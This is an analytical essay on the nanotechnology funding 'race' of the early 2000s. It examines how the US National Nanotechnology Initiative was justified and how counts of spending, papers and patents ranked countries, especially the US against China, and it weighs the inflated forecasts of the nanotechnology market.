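# The nanotechnology funding race of the early 2000s and its likeness to AI race rhetoric

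## How national nanotechnology programs came to be called a race

Nanotechnology is research and engineering on structures of about 1 to 100 nanometers. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, roughly the width of ten hydrogen atoms. Surfaces and quantum effects matter more at that scale than in bulk, so a material's strength, color or conductivity can change while its chemical composition stays the same. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), through which US federal agencies coordinate and report their spending on this research. Within three years Japan, South Korea, the European Community, Germany, China and Taiwan had announced their own programs, and American advisers, executives and journalists were describing the national programs as a contest for leadership.

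The NNI is an umbrella over existing agencies. *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), the National Research Council's outside review of the initiative, explains that each agency funds projects that serve its own mission and controls its own money, while an interagency committee sets common priorities. The White House budget office's definition of the research agencies should report covers work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers that exploits properties due to small size, as well as building such structures into larger components. Much ordinary chemistry, physics and materials science fits this definition. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), the report behind Clinton's budget request, gives the example of giant magnetoresistance, a magnetic effect that engineers had made the basis of the standard reading head for computer disks within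 ten years of its discovery.

### Drexler's assemblers and Roco's materials research

Much of the public, however, associated the word "nanotechnology" with "assemblers", hypothetical autonomous machines, the size of a protein or smaller, that could build almost any object from its atoms. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, had made the word famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which centered on these machines. The historian Patrick McCray (2005) traced in *Will Small be Beautiful?* how Drexler took this vision to Washington. In June 1992, Drexler told a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore that controlling matter molecule by molecule could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient. Gore was enthusiastic, but many scientists were not, and some held that self-assembling machines of this kind would break basic physical laws.

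Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born mechanical engineer, joined the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1990 and started a small nanoparticle program the following year with about $3 million. He wanted a large national program without the exaggerated claims, and the NNI is mostly his work. It paid for research on catalysts, coatings, electronic devices, drug delivery and the instruments needed to see and move atoms. People in Drexler's circle noticed that they were not included. In a February 2000 mailing-list post, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), a young writer on future technologies, asked how anyone could fill 101 pages on nanotechnology without naming Drexler, his ally Ralph Merkle or the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

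The two meanings were never fully separated, however. Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee in 1998 about manufactured objects that would repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. Drexler later attacked the NNI as timid. The two meanings also imply different kinds of race. If one country built a working assembler first, it might gain a lead that no other country could close, whereas competitors with good laboratories can usually narrow a lead in coatings or catalysts.

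### The argument from foreign strength

The case for a national program developed after the Cold War, when American scientists could no longer justify basic research by pointing to the Soviet Union. Lawmakers expected the next contest to be an economic one against Europe and Asia, and they had read reports of foreign companies profiting from discoveries made in American laboratories. In 1991 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology to benefit the country's electronics industry. According to McCray, such news added to fears among business and government leaders that the United States was falling behind in an important field. By 1998 the House Committee on Science had concluded that science would now serve the country chiefly by making its economy more competitive.

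Staff from several federal agencies began meeting about nanoscale research in November 1996. In May 1997, Roco and two colleagues, Richard Siegel and Evelyn Hu, held a workshop near Washington to compare research around the world. The World Technology Evaluation Center hosted it. The center, originally called the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center, existed to inform policymakers worried about American industry. The organizers reported that Japan and Europe were already funding comprehensive programs, while American work was scattered across a dozen agencies. An expert panel then toured foreign laboratories and published a fuller survey in 1999.

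It is unclear how open the question was when the survey began. Hu told McCray years later that some scientists had been uneasy because Roco seemed to have decided beforehand that the American effort was too small. The findings were mixed. According to the National Science and Technology Council's summary, the United States led in synthesis, chemicals and biological aspects and lagged in nanodevices, ultraprecision engineering and ceramics. Japan was strong in devices, and Europe in coatings and new instruments. A reader could take this as specialization among three research powers about as easily as a race that one of them was losing.

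Roco proposed the initiative at the White House in March 1999, and in June a House subcommittee held a hearing on it. *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999), a report from the science-policy news service FYI, describes the hearing. The chairman, Nick Smith of Michigan, noted how much research was under way in Europe and Japan and asked whether the American effort was sufficient. Paul McWhorter of Sandia National Laboratories told him that the nation had to keep a leadership role. Merkle, then at Xerox, compared the task to developing nuclear weapons or lunar rockets. But all four witnesses also endorsed international cooperation and agreed that American research would weaken if the country tried to isolate it. Eugene Wong of the NSF said the existing mix of competition and cooperation was good for the field.

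The witness who made the deepest impression was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a spherical carbon molecule. He was undergoing chemotherapy, which he described as a blunt tool that nanotechnology could replace with drugs that hit only cancer cells. Smalley also brought up Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, to make the point that its launch had drawn his generation into science and that nanotechnology could do the same for the next one. In later arguments about technology, "Sputnik" usually means a shock from a rival. Smalley asked for someone bold enough to "put a flag in the ground", a frontier image that doesn't imply an opponent.

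The clearest statement of rivalry came from the President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts. PCAST reviewed the plan in November 1999 and wrote to President Clinton on December 14, and the National Science and Technology Council published the review and the letter with its own report. The advisers told the president that nanotechnology was the first economically important technological revolution since the Second World War that the United States had not entered with a commanding lead. The country must not come second, they wrote, because the leader would have "great advantage in the economic and military scene for many decades to come." Neither text contains the word "race", but the advisers described one, a contest between countries in which the leader gains a lasting advantage and the others lose out.

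PCAST did not explain why a country that led in the fundamental research would still lead when the products arrived, even though its members compared nanotechnology with the transistor around 1950 and expected most applications to be 10 or 20 years from a significant market. Their evidence about who was ahead was also thin. They wrote that Europe and Japan were each investing more than the United States, but according to figures Roco published in 2003, this was true in 1997 and no longer true by 1998. Even that comparison is shaky, because the American total for 1997 used a narrower definition of nanotechnology than the total for 2000.

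The endorsement was also not wholly independent. Lane co-chaired PCAST and signed its letter, and eight weeks later he sent the NNI report to Congress and cited PCAST's strong endorsement in its favor. Several sentences on foreign competition appear in almost the same words in the PCAST review and the NNI report, including the statement that the United States "does not dominate nanotechnology research." But the NNI report drew a milder conclusion from that statement. It asked for research facilities equal to any in the world, and described the field as a unique opportunity to work with other countries through shared information, joint research and study abroad.

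Clinton left out rivalry when he presented the initiative to the public. His *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California* (2000), delivered on January 21, name no foreign competitor in nanotechnology. He promised a "major new national nanotechnology initiative" worth $500 million and asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and the detection of tumors only a few cells in size. He said the federal government had to pay because some of these goals would take 20 years or more. This is an argument from market failure, that companies will not fund research with such distant returns, and it would hold even if no other country had a nanotechnology program.

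### Rivalry among the other arguments

McCray describes the threat from Japan and Europe as one of many arguments made for nanotechnology funding. Smalley told Congress that nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science", a way to fund individual researchers after years of complaints about giant projects. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, had failed partly because critics could say it served one elite community and one state. Nanotechnology money would reach many disciplines and districts. Trent Lott, the Republican senator from Mississippi, supported the NNI because he hoped that states like his, which received little federal research money, would get some of the new facilities. Physicists, chemists and engineers saw a chance to recover from a decade of stagnant budgets. Semiconductor companies lobbied hard in the summer of 2000 because they expected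 to reach the physical limits of existing chips. One participant in the founding of the NNI called their support critical.

McCray ranks two broader appeals above all of these: the claim that progress toward the nanoscale was inevitable and the promise of almost limitless improvement in daily life. He bases this judgment on testimony, brochures and interviews. These sources show which arguments advocates chose, but they are weaker evidence of which ones won votes. They do establish that Congress heard far more than warnings about foreign competitors, and that some of the most effective advocates, especially Smalley, spent much of their time on other arguments.

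Those who raised objections to the program argued about its management, and in McCray's account none of them disputed that Japan and Europe were strong competitors. Some Republicans expected a plan spread over many agencies to duplicate research. Congress's research service noted that large-scale applications were at least a decade away. Supporters of a doubled NSF budget did not want the new program to take money from existing ones. Christopher Bond, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that controlled the NSF's budget, said he was skeptical of such multi-agency initiatives, and his Democratic counterpart, Barbara Mikulski, wanted a long-term plan.

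In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised a different objection in the magazine *Wired*. He warned that self-replicating nanomachines might escape control and destroy ecosystems, a scenario known as "grey goo", and he urged a moratorium on further research. He was objecting to Drexler's assemblers, which the NNI was hardly funding. Advocates nevertheless worried about a public reaction like the one against genetically modified food, and Bond raised that comparison at a hearing in May. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay affected the congressional debate. That autumn Congress approved about $465 million of the $495 million requested, 72 percent more than the year before.

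### Which programs came first

Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, lists when other governments announced national programs: Japan in April 2001, South Korea in July 2001, the European Community in March 2002, Germany in May 2002, China during 2002 and Taiwan in September 2002. By 2005 about 80 countries had nanotechnology activities, which Roco describes as "partially inspired or motivated by the NNI." The Congressional Research Service made a stronger claim in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a 2015 briefing for Congress, which called the NNI the world's first national nanotechnology program and said that other nations had followed the American lead.

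The documents that made the case for the NNI contradict the strong version. Advocates in 1999 and 2000 needed to show that foreign programs already existed, and the National Science and Technology Council listed them in an appendix:

| Country or region | Activity under way before the NNI |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | LINK Nanotechnology Programme, created in 1988 |
| European Union | Nanoelectronics research network from 1992; nanotechnology projects in successive research programs |
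| Japan | Several ministry programs, about $120 million in 1997 |
| South Korea | National focus area since 1995 |
| Singapore | National program begun in 1995 |
| Germany | About $50 million a year; six "competence centers" from 1998 |
| China | Ten-year "Climbing Project on Nanometer Science", close to completion in early 2000 |

China's entry also shows why its starting date is hard to fix. In 2000 the ten-year project was ending and the government was planning major new activities. Roco dates the national program that followed to 2002, but China's first organized effort began in about 1990, a decade before Clinton's speech.

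The NNI was new in gathering scattered research under one definition, one published budget total and one coordinating body, and other governments copied this form. In an overview of government funding around the world, Roco (2003) reported that Japan, Korea and China had set up national coordinating offices similar to the American one, and that Japan, Taiwan, Germany, Britain and others had recently taken up several of the NSF's research priorities. Government spending abroad also rose steeply after 2000. It is harder to say how much of that rise was due to the NNI, because Germany was already planning to scale up and China was considering new activities before the NNI was announced. Roco also led the initiative, so his account of its influence is not disinterested. The NNI most likely sped up and reshaped foreign programs that its founders had cited as the reason to act.

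The American officials who listed other governments' programs described the aims mostly in commercial terms. Japan had designed its programs to make its companies the leaders in developing the technology, and also hoped that a young field would make its researchers "more proactive and less traditional". Taiwan was spending more to keep a leading position in information technology. Germany's centers were meant to connect scientists with venture capital and encourage start-ups. These descriptions come from a document written to win money from Congress, so the officials had a reason to make foreign governments look purposeful. Several of the European projects fit this picture poorly, since they were networks for collaboration between researchers, including one meant to get aerosol scientists and materials scientists to work together.

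### From falling behind to being chased

The Bush administration kept and enlarged the initiative. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, national security returned as a leading reason to fund research, and nanotechnology benefited. During the 2003 House debate, Mike Honda, the lead Democratic cosponsor of a nanotechnology bill, said in a statement carried by SpaceNews that it was important for the United States to "lead the world" in the new industry. On December 3, 2003, Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorized $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, including the NSF and the Department of Energy. The Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health stayed in the NNI although the act did not cover them. Congress also required an advisory panel to review the program, as PCAST explained in 2005 in its first report as that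 panel.

In 1999, PCAST's members had warned that the United States had no early lead. Now they found that the NNI had given the country the global lead and that others were "aggressively chasing" it. Physics Today's *US Nanotech Program Strong, but International Race Is On* (2005) used the word "race" in its headline. Floyd Kvamme, the council's co-chair and a veteran of the semiconductor industry, was calmer. He told a House subcommittee that the report's concerns about foreign competition and the workforce were cautionary notes. Most of the council's recommendations dealt with closer ties to industry and to state programs. Jim O'Connor, a vice president of Motorola, was more alarmed. He testified that the American lead was in jeopardy and called the faster growth of government funding in Europe and Asia a wake-up call. The record of that June's hearing, the House Committee on Science's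 *Nanotechnology* (2005), has the subtitle "Where Does the U.S. Stand?"

O'Connor gave being ahead as the reason for urgency in 2005, although being behind had been a reason to spend in 1999. The case for funding therefore depended less on who was leading than on the premise that leadership in research brings a lasting advantage. PCAST itself gave reason to doubt that premise when it reported in 2005 that most observers still considered nanotechnology to be at an early stage, with its effect on the world economy yet to be seen.

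Roco had drawn the opposite conclusion from the field's immaturity. His June 2003 overview described nanotechnology as "mostly in a precompetitive phase", with major applications more than five years away and not yet well defined. In that phase countries have much to gain from sharing the work. They all need common measurement standards, trained people and an understanding of how matter behaves at the nanoscale, and one country's progress on these does not stop others from using the results. Roco, who had earlier told the White House that America lagged behind Europe, saw good opportunities for "win-win partnering". His agency, the NSF, already had agreements with the European Commission and Japan. In 2002 it held four workshops with the Commission, on subjects ranging from manufacturing to nanotechnology's effects on society, and the two bodies sponsored a joint call for research proposals.

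## What counts of money, papers and patents measured

People who described nanotechnology as a race compared countries by government spending, papers and patents. Spending measures the input to research, while papers and patents measure its documented output but not whether it leads to products or benefits. All three measures depend on the rule for what counts as nanotechnology, and changing that rule could change how the countries rank.

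### Government spending

Roco's overview of June 2003 has a table of government spending by region, in millions of dollars a year. The last three columns follow from his figures:

| Region | 1997 | 2003 | Growth | Share in 1997 | Share in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 126 | about 650 | 5.2 times | 29% | 21% |
| Japan | 120 | about 800 | 6.7 times | 28% | 26% |
| United States | 116 | 774 | 6.7 times | 27% | 26% |
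| Others | 70 | about 800 | 11.4 times | 16% | 26% |
| Total | 432 | about 3,024 | 7.0 times | 100% | 100% |

The printed total for 1997 is 423, but the figures for the four regions add up to 432, the total Roco gives in his text and uses to calculate his percentages.

American spending rose almost sevenfold in six years, yet the American share slipped from about 27 percent to 26 percent because nearly all the other governments increased their spending as fast. The "others", a group that included China, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, gained the most. A supporter of the NNI could answer that the money at least held the country's position. If the United States had stayed at $116 million while the rest grew as they did, its share in 2003 would have been about 5 percent. That estimate holds only if the other governments would have spent as much without an American program to match.

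The notes under the table show how much the growth rates depend on accounting methods. Roco converted European budgets at 1.1 euros to the dollar through 2002 and at 0.9 euros for 2003. Western Europe's budget therefore rose 63 percent in dollars, from $400 million to $650 million, but only 33 percent in euros, from €440 million to €585 million. At the 2002 rate, the 2003 budget would have been about $532 million, so $118 million of the $250 million increase came from the exchange rate. The American fiscal year also starts six months before most others, which makes budgets harder to compare in a period when they were growing by half in a year.

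The American total also depends on what agencies choose to report as nanotechnology. For 2022 they reported $2.52 billion, according to the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)*, an outside review that Congress requires. That sum includes $352 million, or 14 percent, from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an agency that prepares for health emergencies. All but about $2 million of BARDA's contribution was supplemental money, outside the regular budget. In 2003 the National Institutes of Health accounted for 8 percent of NNI spending, and in 2022 the health department as a whole accounted for 45 percent, so the totals for the two years cover rather different programs.

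Estimates of Chinese spending differ far more. *China triples spending on nanotechnology over past five years* (China Daily, 2011) reported that China's national nanotechnology committee put the total for 2006 to 2010 at over 5 billion yuan ($760 million), or about $150 million a year. A press release, *Annual Global Nanotechnology Research Funding Running at $10 Billion Per Year* (2011), put Chinese spending in 2011 alone at $1.3 billion at market exchange rates, or $2.25 billion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. Using the higher figure, it announced that China would for the first time outspend the United States, which was spending $2.18 billion. The adjustment suits researchers' salaries much better than equipment bought abroad, such as electron microscopes.

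Earlier estimates have the same problem. The consulting firm Lux Research estimated Chinese government spending in 2005 at $250 million. IDA's *Nanoscience and Technology in China* includes this figure but warns that the true amount is difficult to determine. The committee's total for all five years from 2001 to 2005 was 1.5 billion yuan, about $228 million at the exchange rate China Daily used. Pharma Manufacturing's *China, India and Russia Are Gaining Edge in Nanotechnology* reported that Lux ranked China second in the world for 2006, with $906 million at purchasing power parity. At ordinary exchange rates, Japan was second, with $975 million. A European Commission study cited in *Tracking the Current Rise of Chinese Pharmaceutical Bionanotechnology* ranked China ninth in absolute funding in 2004 and third after adjusting for purchasing power.

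The lowest figure, about 1 billion yuan ($142 million) as of 2015, comes from the National Academies' *A Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2020). The committee added "if accurate" and suggested that lower costs and narrower priorities might explain why the figure was so far below American spending. A simpler explanation is that it covers a single research program, while the NNI total includes every participating agency. The high estimates may cover more than the NNI does. In 2009 a witness told the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, that the Chinese government funded much more than basic research, which was the main focus of US government funding. China Daily's report does not specify whether the total it gives includes provincial or company money. Estimates for neighboring years differ by a factor of eight,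 so spending figures could not establish when, or whether, China overtook the United States.

### Papers

Counting nanotechnology papers requires a search definition, a rule for deciding which papers to include. One method is to choose a list of journals. Leydesdorff and Zhou (2006), in *Nanotechnology as a Field of Science*, began with the six journals in a large citation database that had "nano" in their main titles in 2004. They added journals that accounted for at least 1 percent of the citations to or from any of the six, which brought the total to 67. Many of these were general chemistry and physics journals, so they looked for a core by measuring "betweenness centrality", which is how often a journal lies on the shortest chains of citation links between other journals. A journal that connects chemistry with physics scores high. Ten journals stood out, including *Nano Letters* but also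 *Chemical Physics Letters*, which the Library of Congress files under chemistry.

Leydesdorff and Wagner (2009) reported in *Is the United States losing ground in science?* that the European Union's 25 members together published more papers in these ten journals than the United States did, although American papers drew more citations. The EU's share was falling by more than a percentage point a year, and the American share had been rising since 2003.

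Leydesdorff (2009), in *The delineation of nanoscience and nanotechnology in terms of journals and patents*, repeated the procedure with the 2005 edition of the database. Twelve journals now had "nano" in their titles. A new one on nanobioscience brought in a group of life-science journals, and the wider set grew from 67 to 142. Of the twelve journals in the new core, eight came from the old list and four were new, including *Nature Materials* and *Advanced Drug Delivery Reviews*. Two chemistry journals dropped out. In this set the United States now published more papers than the EU, which had gained two members in the meantime. The trend also reversed, and the American share fell faster than the European one. Because the two analyses covered overlapping years, the change in ranking came from the list of journals. China's share rose on both lists.

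Later analysts mostly searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, which catches papers in any journal. The National Academies committee of 2020 used this method and found about 30,000 nanotechnology papers worldwide in 2000, including about 10,000 from the United States and 3,000 from China. For 2017 it found about 200,000, including 40,000 from the United States and 70,000 from China. American output had quadrupled, while the American share fell from a third to a fifth. By this count, the EU published more than the United States in every year. China led in volume and had also become the largest contributor to the most-cited 1 percent of papers.

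The year China passed the United States in nanotechnology papers depends on the search used to count them. Lux counted 13,049 papers from China and 11,818 from the United States in 2009, according to Scientific American's *Heady days of nanotech funding behind it, the U.S. faces big challenges*. Other counts put the change in 2011 or 2013. None of these counts shows the United States regaining the lead, and the 2025 National Academies committee found that the gap had kept widening.

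### Patents

Inventors usually file for a patent at home first, so a count from one patent office favors its own country and can distort the ranking of the others. The US office classed 336 patents issued in 2005 as nanotechnology. Leydesdorff and Wagner counted 1,027 inventors on them, including 152 from Japan but only 33 from Germany. Leydesdorff then counted 762 international patent filings from 2006 that the European Patent Office had tagged as nanotechnology. Germany, with 88, was much closer to Japan, with 120. The United States had 330 and China 11.

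The definition matters even more for totals. For 2005, Leydesdorff and Wagner found 1,539 patents worldwide in the international class for nanotechnology and 9,671 under the European tag.

The National Academies committee reported in 2020 that, as of 2015, the United States still led in filings at the American and European patent offices. But in a worldwide count from the database of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, China had about 52 percent of nanotechnology patents and the United States about 15 percent. These findings can both be true because most Chinese patents exist only in China, so a count of American or European filings leaves them out.

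Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing nanotechnology landscapes in the US and China*, compared the two national offices directly. Roco was one of the authors. They searched titles and abstracts for the same keywords in both offices, removed false matches such as "nanosecond", and counted only patents on inventions:

| 2001–2017 | US patent office | Chinese patent office |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology patents granted | 42,496 | 73,634 |
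| Granted patents as a share of applications | 60.2% | 36.5% |
| Inventions patented in that office only | 16.6% | 81.7% |
| Companies among the 20 largest holders | 11 | 1 |
| Patents from the other country | 1,632 from China | 3,534 from the US |

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of state research institutes, held the most patents in China, with 5,108, and IBM held the most in the United States, with 1,500. Tsinghua University held about half of the Chinese patents in the United States, most of them jointly with the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai (Foxconn), which had paid for a nanotechnology center at the university.

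These figures are indirect evidence about quality. Patenting an invention abroad costs money, so applicants tend to do it for inventions they expect to sell or license there. The comparison makes the United States look somewhat better than it was, because almost 30 percent of the patents at its patent office came from other countries, where the applicants had usually filed already. But even if every invention patented only in the United States was American, no more than about a quarter of American inventions were patented only at home, compared with at least three-quarters of Chinese ones.

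The low Chinese grant rate is weaker evidence, because Chinese patenting surged after 2014 and many recent applications may still have been awaiting a decision. A university with no plans to sell abroad also has little reason to file there, however good the invention. Still, the records suggest that a typical Chinese patent was further from a product than a typical American one. Bai Chunli of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the committee's conference in 2011 that China did not sufficiently understand what industry needed from nanotechnology, China Daily reported.

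Official accounts of China's position still rely on totals. A white paper from the country's National Center for Nanoscience and Technology credited China with more than 464,000 nanotechnology patents since 2000, or 43 percent of the world total (Li, 2025, *White paper names China as world leader in nanotechnology development*).

### Research across borders

Rankings assign each paper or patent to a country, but much of the research involved several countries. *Follow the money*, a 2010 analysis by Shapira and Wang, identified more than 91,500 nanotechnology papers published between August 2008 and July 2009. Authors in the United States contributed to 23 percent of them and authors in China to 22 percent, followed by Germany and Japan with 8 percent each. A paper with authors in two countries counted toward both countries' shares.

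Shapira and Wang used the acknowledgments in which researchers thank their funders to connect papers with the programs that paid for them. A major citation database had recorded these acknowledgments since 2008, and about 67 percent of the papers, more than 61,300, had one. The method misses work whose authors named no sponsor, including some that governments paid for through general university budgets. The National Natural Science Foundation of China supported the most papers, 10,200, ahead of the US National Science Foundation with 6,700.

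Although governments had set up their programs as national initiatives, 23 percent of the papers had authors in more than one country. Researchers in the United States worked with colleagues in China more often than with those in any other country. Some papers acknowledged funders in two countries, and China was the hub for such joint funding in Asia, including with Japan. The EU required much of its cross-border work as a condition of funding. Chinese authors had foreign co-authors on 17 percent of their papers, the lowest share.

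Shapira and Wang measured quality roughly, by the share of a sponsor's papers that received at least five citations within a year. That share was 11.4 percent for the US National Science Foundation and 4.7 percent for its Chinese counterpart. Among the 25 largest sponsors, those that concentrated their money in fewer institutions generally had less-cited papers. Shapira and Wang suggested that competition among many institutions leads to fairer review and better projects. If they are right, a government that picks a few national champions to win a race may get weaker research for its money. But the correlation is based on only 25 sponsors, which also differed in language, field and age. Early citations also favor researchers in well-connected groups, and the comparison cannot separate that advantage from the effect of how a sponsor spread its grants.

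Research ties between the United States and China later weakened. Marini and Sá (2026), in *U.S.-China Rivalry and Scientific Nationalism in Nanotechnology*, examined about 49,000 papers from 2012 to 2024 that ranked among the most-cited 10 percent in the field. By scientific nationalism they mean putting a state's interests ahead of the norms of open collaboration. Papers with authors in both countries rose from 193 in 2012 to 626 in 2019, then fell to 260 in 2023. Papers by authors in China that acknowledged American funding fell from 291 in 2018 to 61 in 2023. The decline followed several American measures that treated research links with China as a security risk, including the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. The pandemic overlapped with the decline, but China's collaboration with the rest of the world did not collapse in the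 same way, which suggests a cause specific to the relationship with the United States.

Marini and Sá also tested whether American-funded research lost influence. They compared the change in its citation rank between 2012–2017 and 2018–2023 with the change for other papers. American-funded papers lost about half a percentile or more, depending on the method, in a sample that spans only ten percentiles. This result is less secure than the fall in joint papers. A percentile is a rank, so better-cited Chinese papers push others down even if American research stays as good. More than 60 percent of the papers had an author in China, and the citation rank of American-funded work was already falling before 2018. Marini and Sá advise caution about blaming policy. Their evidence shows that cooperation shrank after the American government began to treat the field as a security contest, and it suggests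 that American research may have suffered as a result.

### The 2025 finding on American leadership

The 2025 National Academies committee concluded that the United States "is losing its leadership in nanotechnology." It based this on the numbers of papers and high-impact papers and on the worldwide patent count, in which China passed the United States in 2010. It did not cite the count of patents at the U.S. patent office for this finding, although the same chapter includes one.

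These counts deserve to be taken seriously as warning signs. Analysts disagree about levels and dates, but China's share of papers rises under every search definition, from a list of ten journals to a search for any word that begins with "nano". China also leads in the most-cited papers, which partly answers the objection that much of its work is mediocre. Research can precede products by a decade or more, so a government that waits for lost sales may learn too late that it has fallen behind. Beyond the counts, the committee found aging equipment in American laboratories and a shortage of money to replace it.

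The 2020 committee's finding that the United States had lost its leadership claims more than its counts can support. By its keyword count, the United States never led in papers if the EU is treated as one competitor. The American share fell as the field grew much larger, but American output still grew fourfold between 2000 and 2017 before it leveled off. The committee stated that the loss of leadership harms national security and the economy, but counts of papers and patents do not measure who earns revenue or gains jobs from the technology. In the same chapter, the committee criticizes research facilities for judging themselves by papers and citations, because these miss economic impact and training. The committee's task was to review laboratories and equipment, and evidence of decline strengthened its case for spending more on them.

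The National Academies committee of 2020 had looked at much of the same data but thought it unrealistic for the United States to lead in every area. It advised the government to choose the few where leadership mattered most. Leydesdorff and Wagner went further and questioned whether a country can lose when others contribute to science, since newcomers bring colleagues, partners and knowledge that everyone can use. Their argument is stronger for published papers, which anyone can build on, than for patents, which let their owners stop others from using an invention.

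## What the programs and the market forecasts produced

Governments wanted industries, jobs and useful products from nanotechnology, and papers and patents were only early signs of progress toward them. In 2001 the NSF forecast that nanotechnology would account for more than $1 trillion a year in worldwide production within 10 to 15 years, with about 2 million workers. In 2004 Lux Research forecast $2.6 trillion in product revenue by 2014. Lux later counted more than $1 trillion for 2013, but that total includes the full price of every product that contains some nanotechnology.

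### The forecasts

In *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, Roco (2001) explained how the NSF's figures were produced. The trillion dollars came from information supplied by industry. Roco divided it by an assumed $500,000 of production per worker to get 2 million workers, then divided the workers among regions in proportion to one microscope maker's sales. The United States accounted for 40 to 45 percent of those sales, so it would need 800,000 to 900,000 workers. Roco also described the trillion in two ways, as annual "industrial production" and as the value of products "affected by nanotechnology". The second can be far larger, because it counts the whole value of a product even if nanotechnology affects only a small component.

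The forecast changed as people repeated it. ITI Techmedia, a Scottish technology-development body, reported that the expected date of a trillion-dollar market had moved up from 2015 to 2010. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes a passage in which the consultancy Cientifica gave the expected workforce as 200 million, a hundred times the original number.

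Lux expected products with "emerging" nanotechnology to grow from less than 0.1 percent of world manufacturing output to 15 percent in ten years. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *$2.6 trillion in products will incorporate emerging nanotechnology* (2004), the firm modeled 42 product segments and interviewed more than 100 executives and researchers. Lux expected revenue from these products to reach $292 billion in 2009 and grow fastest after that. It also forecast that 10 million manufacturing jobs would involve such products, which is not the same as 10 million new jobs. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reports that its committee could not verify the basis for Lux's revenue estimates.

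### Counting whole products

Lux tracked nanotechnology through three stages of production, from raw nanomaterials such as nanotubes, to intermediate goods such as coatings and memory chips, to finished nano-enabled products such as cars and computers. It estimated total revenue for 2004 at $158 billion, but 92 percent of that came from established materials and processes, including metal alloys and microchips. Emerging nanotechnology accounted for less than $13 billion, nearly all of it in finished goods.

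This method inflates totals. Suppose a carmaker puts a $10 nano-coating on each of a million cars that sell for $30,000. A count of materials would rise by the $10 million that the coating supplier earns, while a count of nano-enabled products would rise by $30 billion. The second count would rise by just as much if the coating had replaced an ordinary one at the same price and no driver could tell the difference.

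Lux was open about this, forecasting that sales of basic nanomaterials would reach only $13 billion in 2014, half of 1 percent of its headline figure. Matthew Nordan, the firm's vice president of research, said in Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* that nanotechnology is a set of tools rather than an industry, and that its economic impact comes from how companies use the materials. His argument is reasonable, because ten cents' worth of nanoparticles may be the reason a $100 drug works, and counting only sales of materials would leave that out. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* similarly defended broad measures after another market report put 2015 sales at $26 billion.

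Neither count measures how much better a product is than the best alternative made without nanotechnology. Lux came closer with a finding, reported in *Nano World* (2006), that nano-enabled products sold for an average of 11 percent more than comparable goods. Lux put 2005 sales of goods with emerging nanotechnology at more than $30 billion. If the average applied to all of them, customers paid about $3 billion extra.

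### How the trillion-dollar forecast came true

Lux's later study found that worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products rose from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013, as PCI Magazine reported. The NSF's forecast therefore came true on time if it is taken loosely to mean the value of products that nanotechnology affected. The study does not show that nanotechnology added a trillion dollars to world production. The NSF and the NNI's coordination office paid for part of the study.

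Lux's own forecast was less accurate. The 2010 figure was roughly on course, but revenue would have had to more than double in a year to reach $2.6 trillion in 2014. At the 2010–2012 growth rate of 47 percent a year, it would have reached about $1.5 trillion.

Much of the expected growth was in electronics. Lux had forecast that half of all electronics and information technology products, by revenue, would contain emerging nanotechnology by 2014. When Lux made that forecast, chipmakers were already shrinking circuits below 100 nanometers. Lux classed some of these chips as established technology and those made with new nanoscale processes as emerging, so the total depended heavily on how it separated the two.

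### Estimates for the United States

Three later sources measured different parts of the American economy. *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2022) reported results from the 2017 Economic Census, in which companies could name nanotechnology research as their main business. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy!* (Kiley, 2023) summarized a study that the NNI had commissioned from the Parnin Group, a consultancy. Kiley, who wrote both, was the industry liaison for the NNI's coordination office. *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reported results from a 2022 federal survey of business research.

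| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lux, 2013 | Full revenue from nano-enabled products | $318 billion |
| Economic Census, 2017 | Revenue of companies whose main business is nanotechnology research | $42 billion; over 3,700 companies; 171,000 employees |
| Parnin Group, 2022 | Revenue of selected nanotechnology companies | $67–83 billion |
| Parnin Group, 2022, with semiconductors | The same, plus the chip industry | $268–297 billion |
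| Business research survey, 2022 | Spending on nanotechnology research, not revenue | $36.7 billion; about 1,270 companies |

The census could undercount, because each company picks a single industry code and a chipmaker would normally pick semiconductors. It may also overcount, because many businesses that chose the nanotechnology code in 2017 probably did little nanotechnology research. The 2022 survey found only about 100 companies under the same code, and they spent $282 million on research of every kind, which is tiny compared with $42 billion in revenue. The survey leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which could explain why it found so few companies but is unlikely to explain why the spending was so low.

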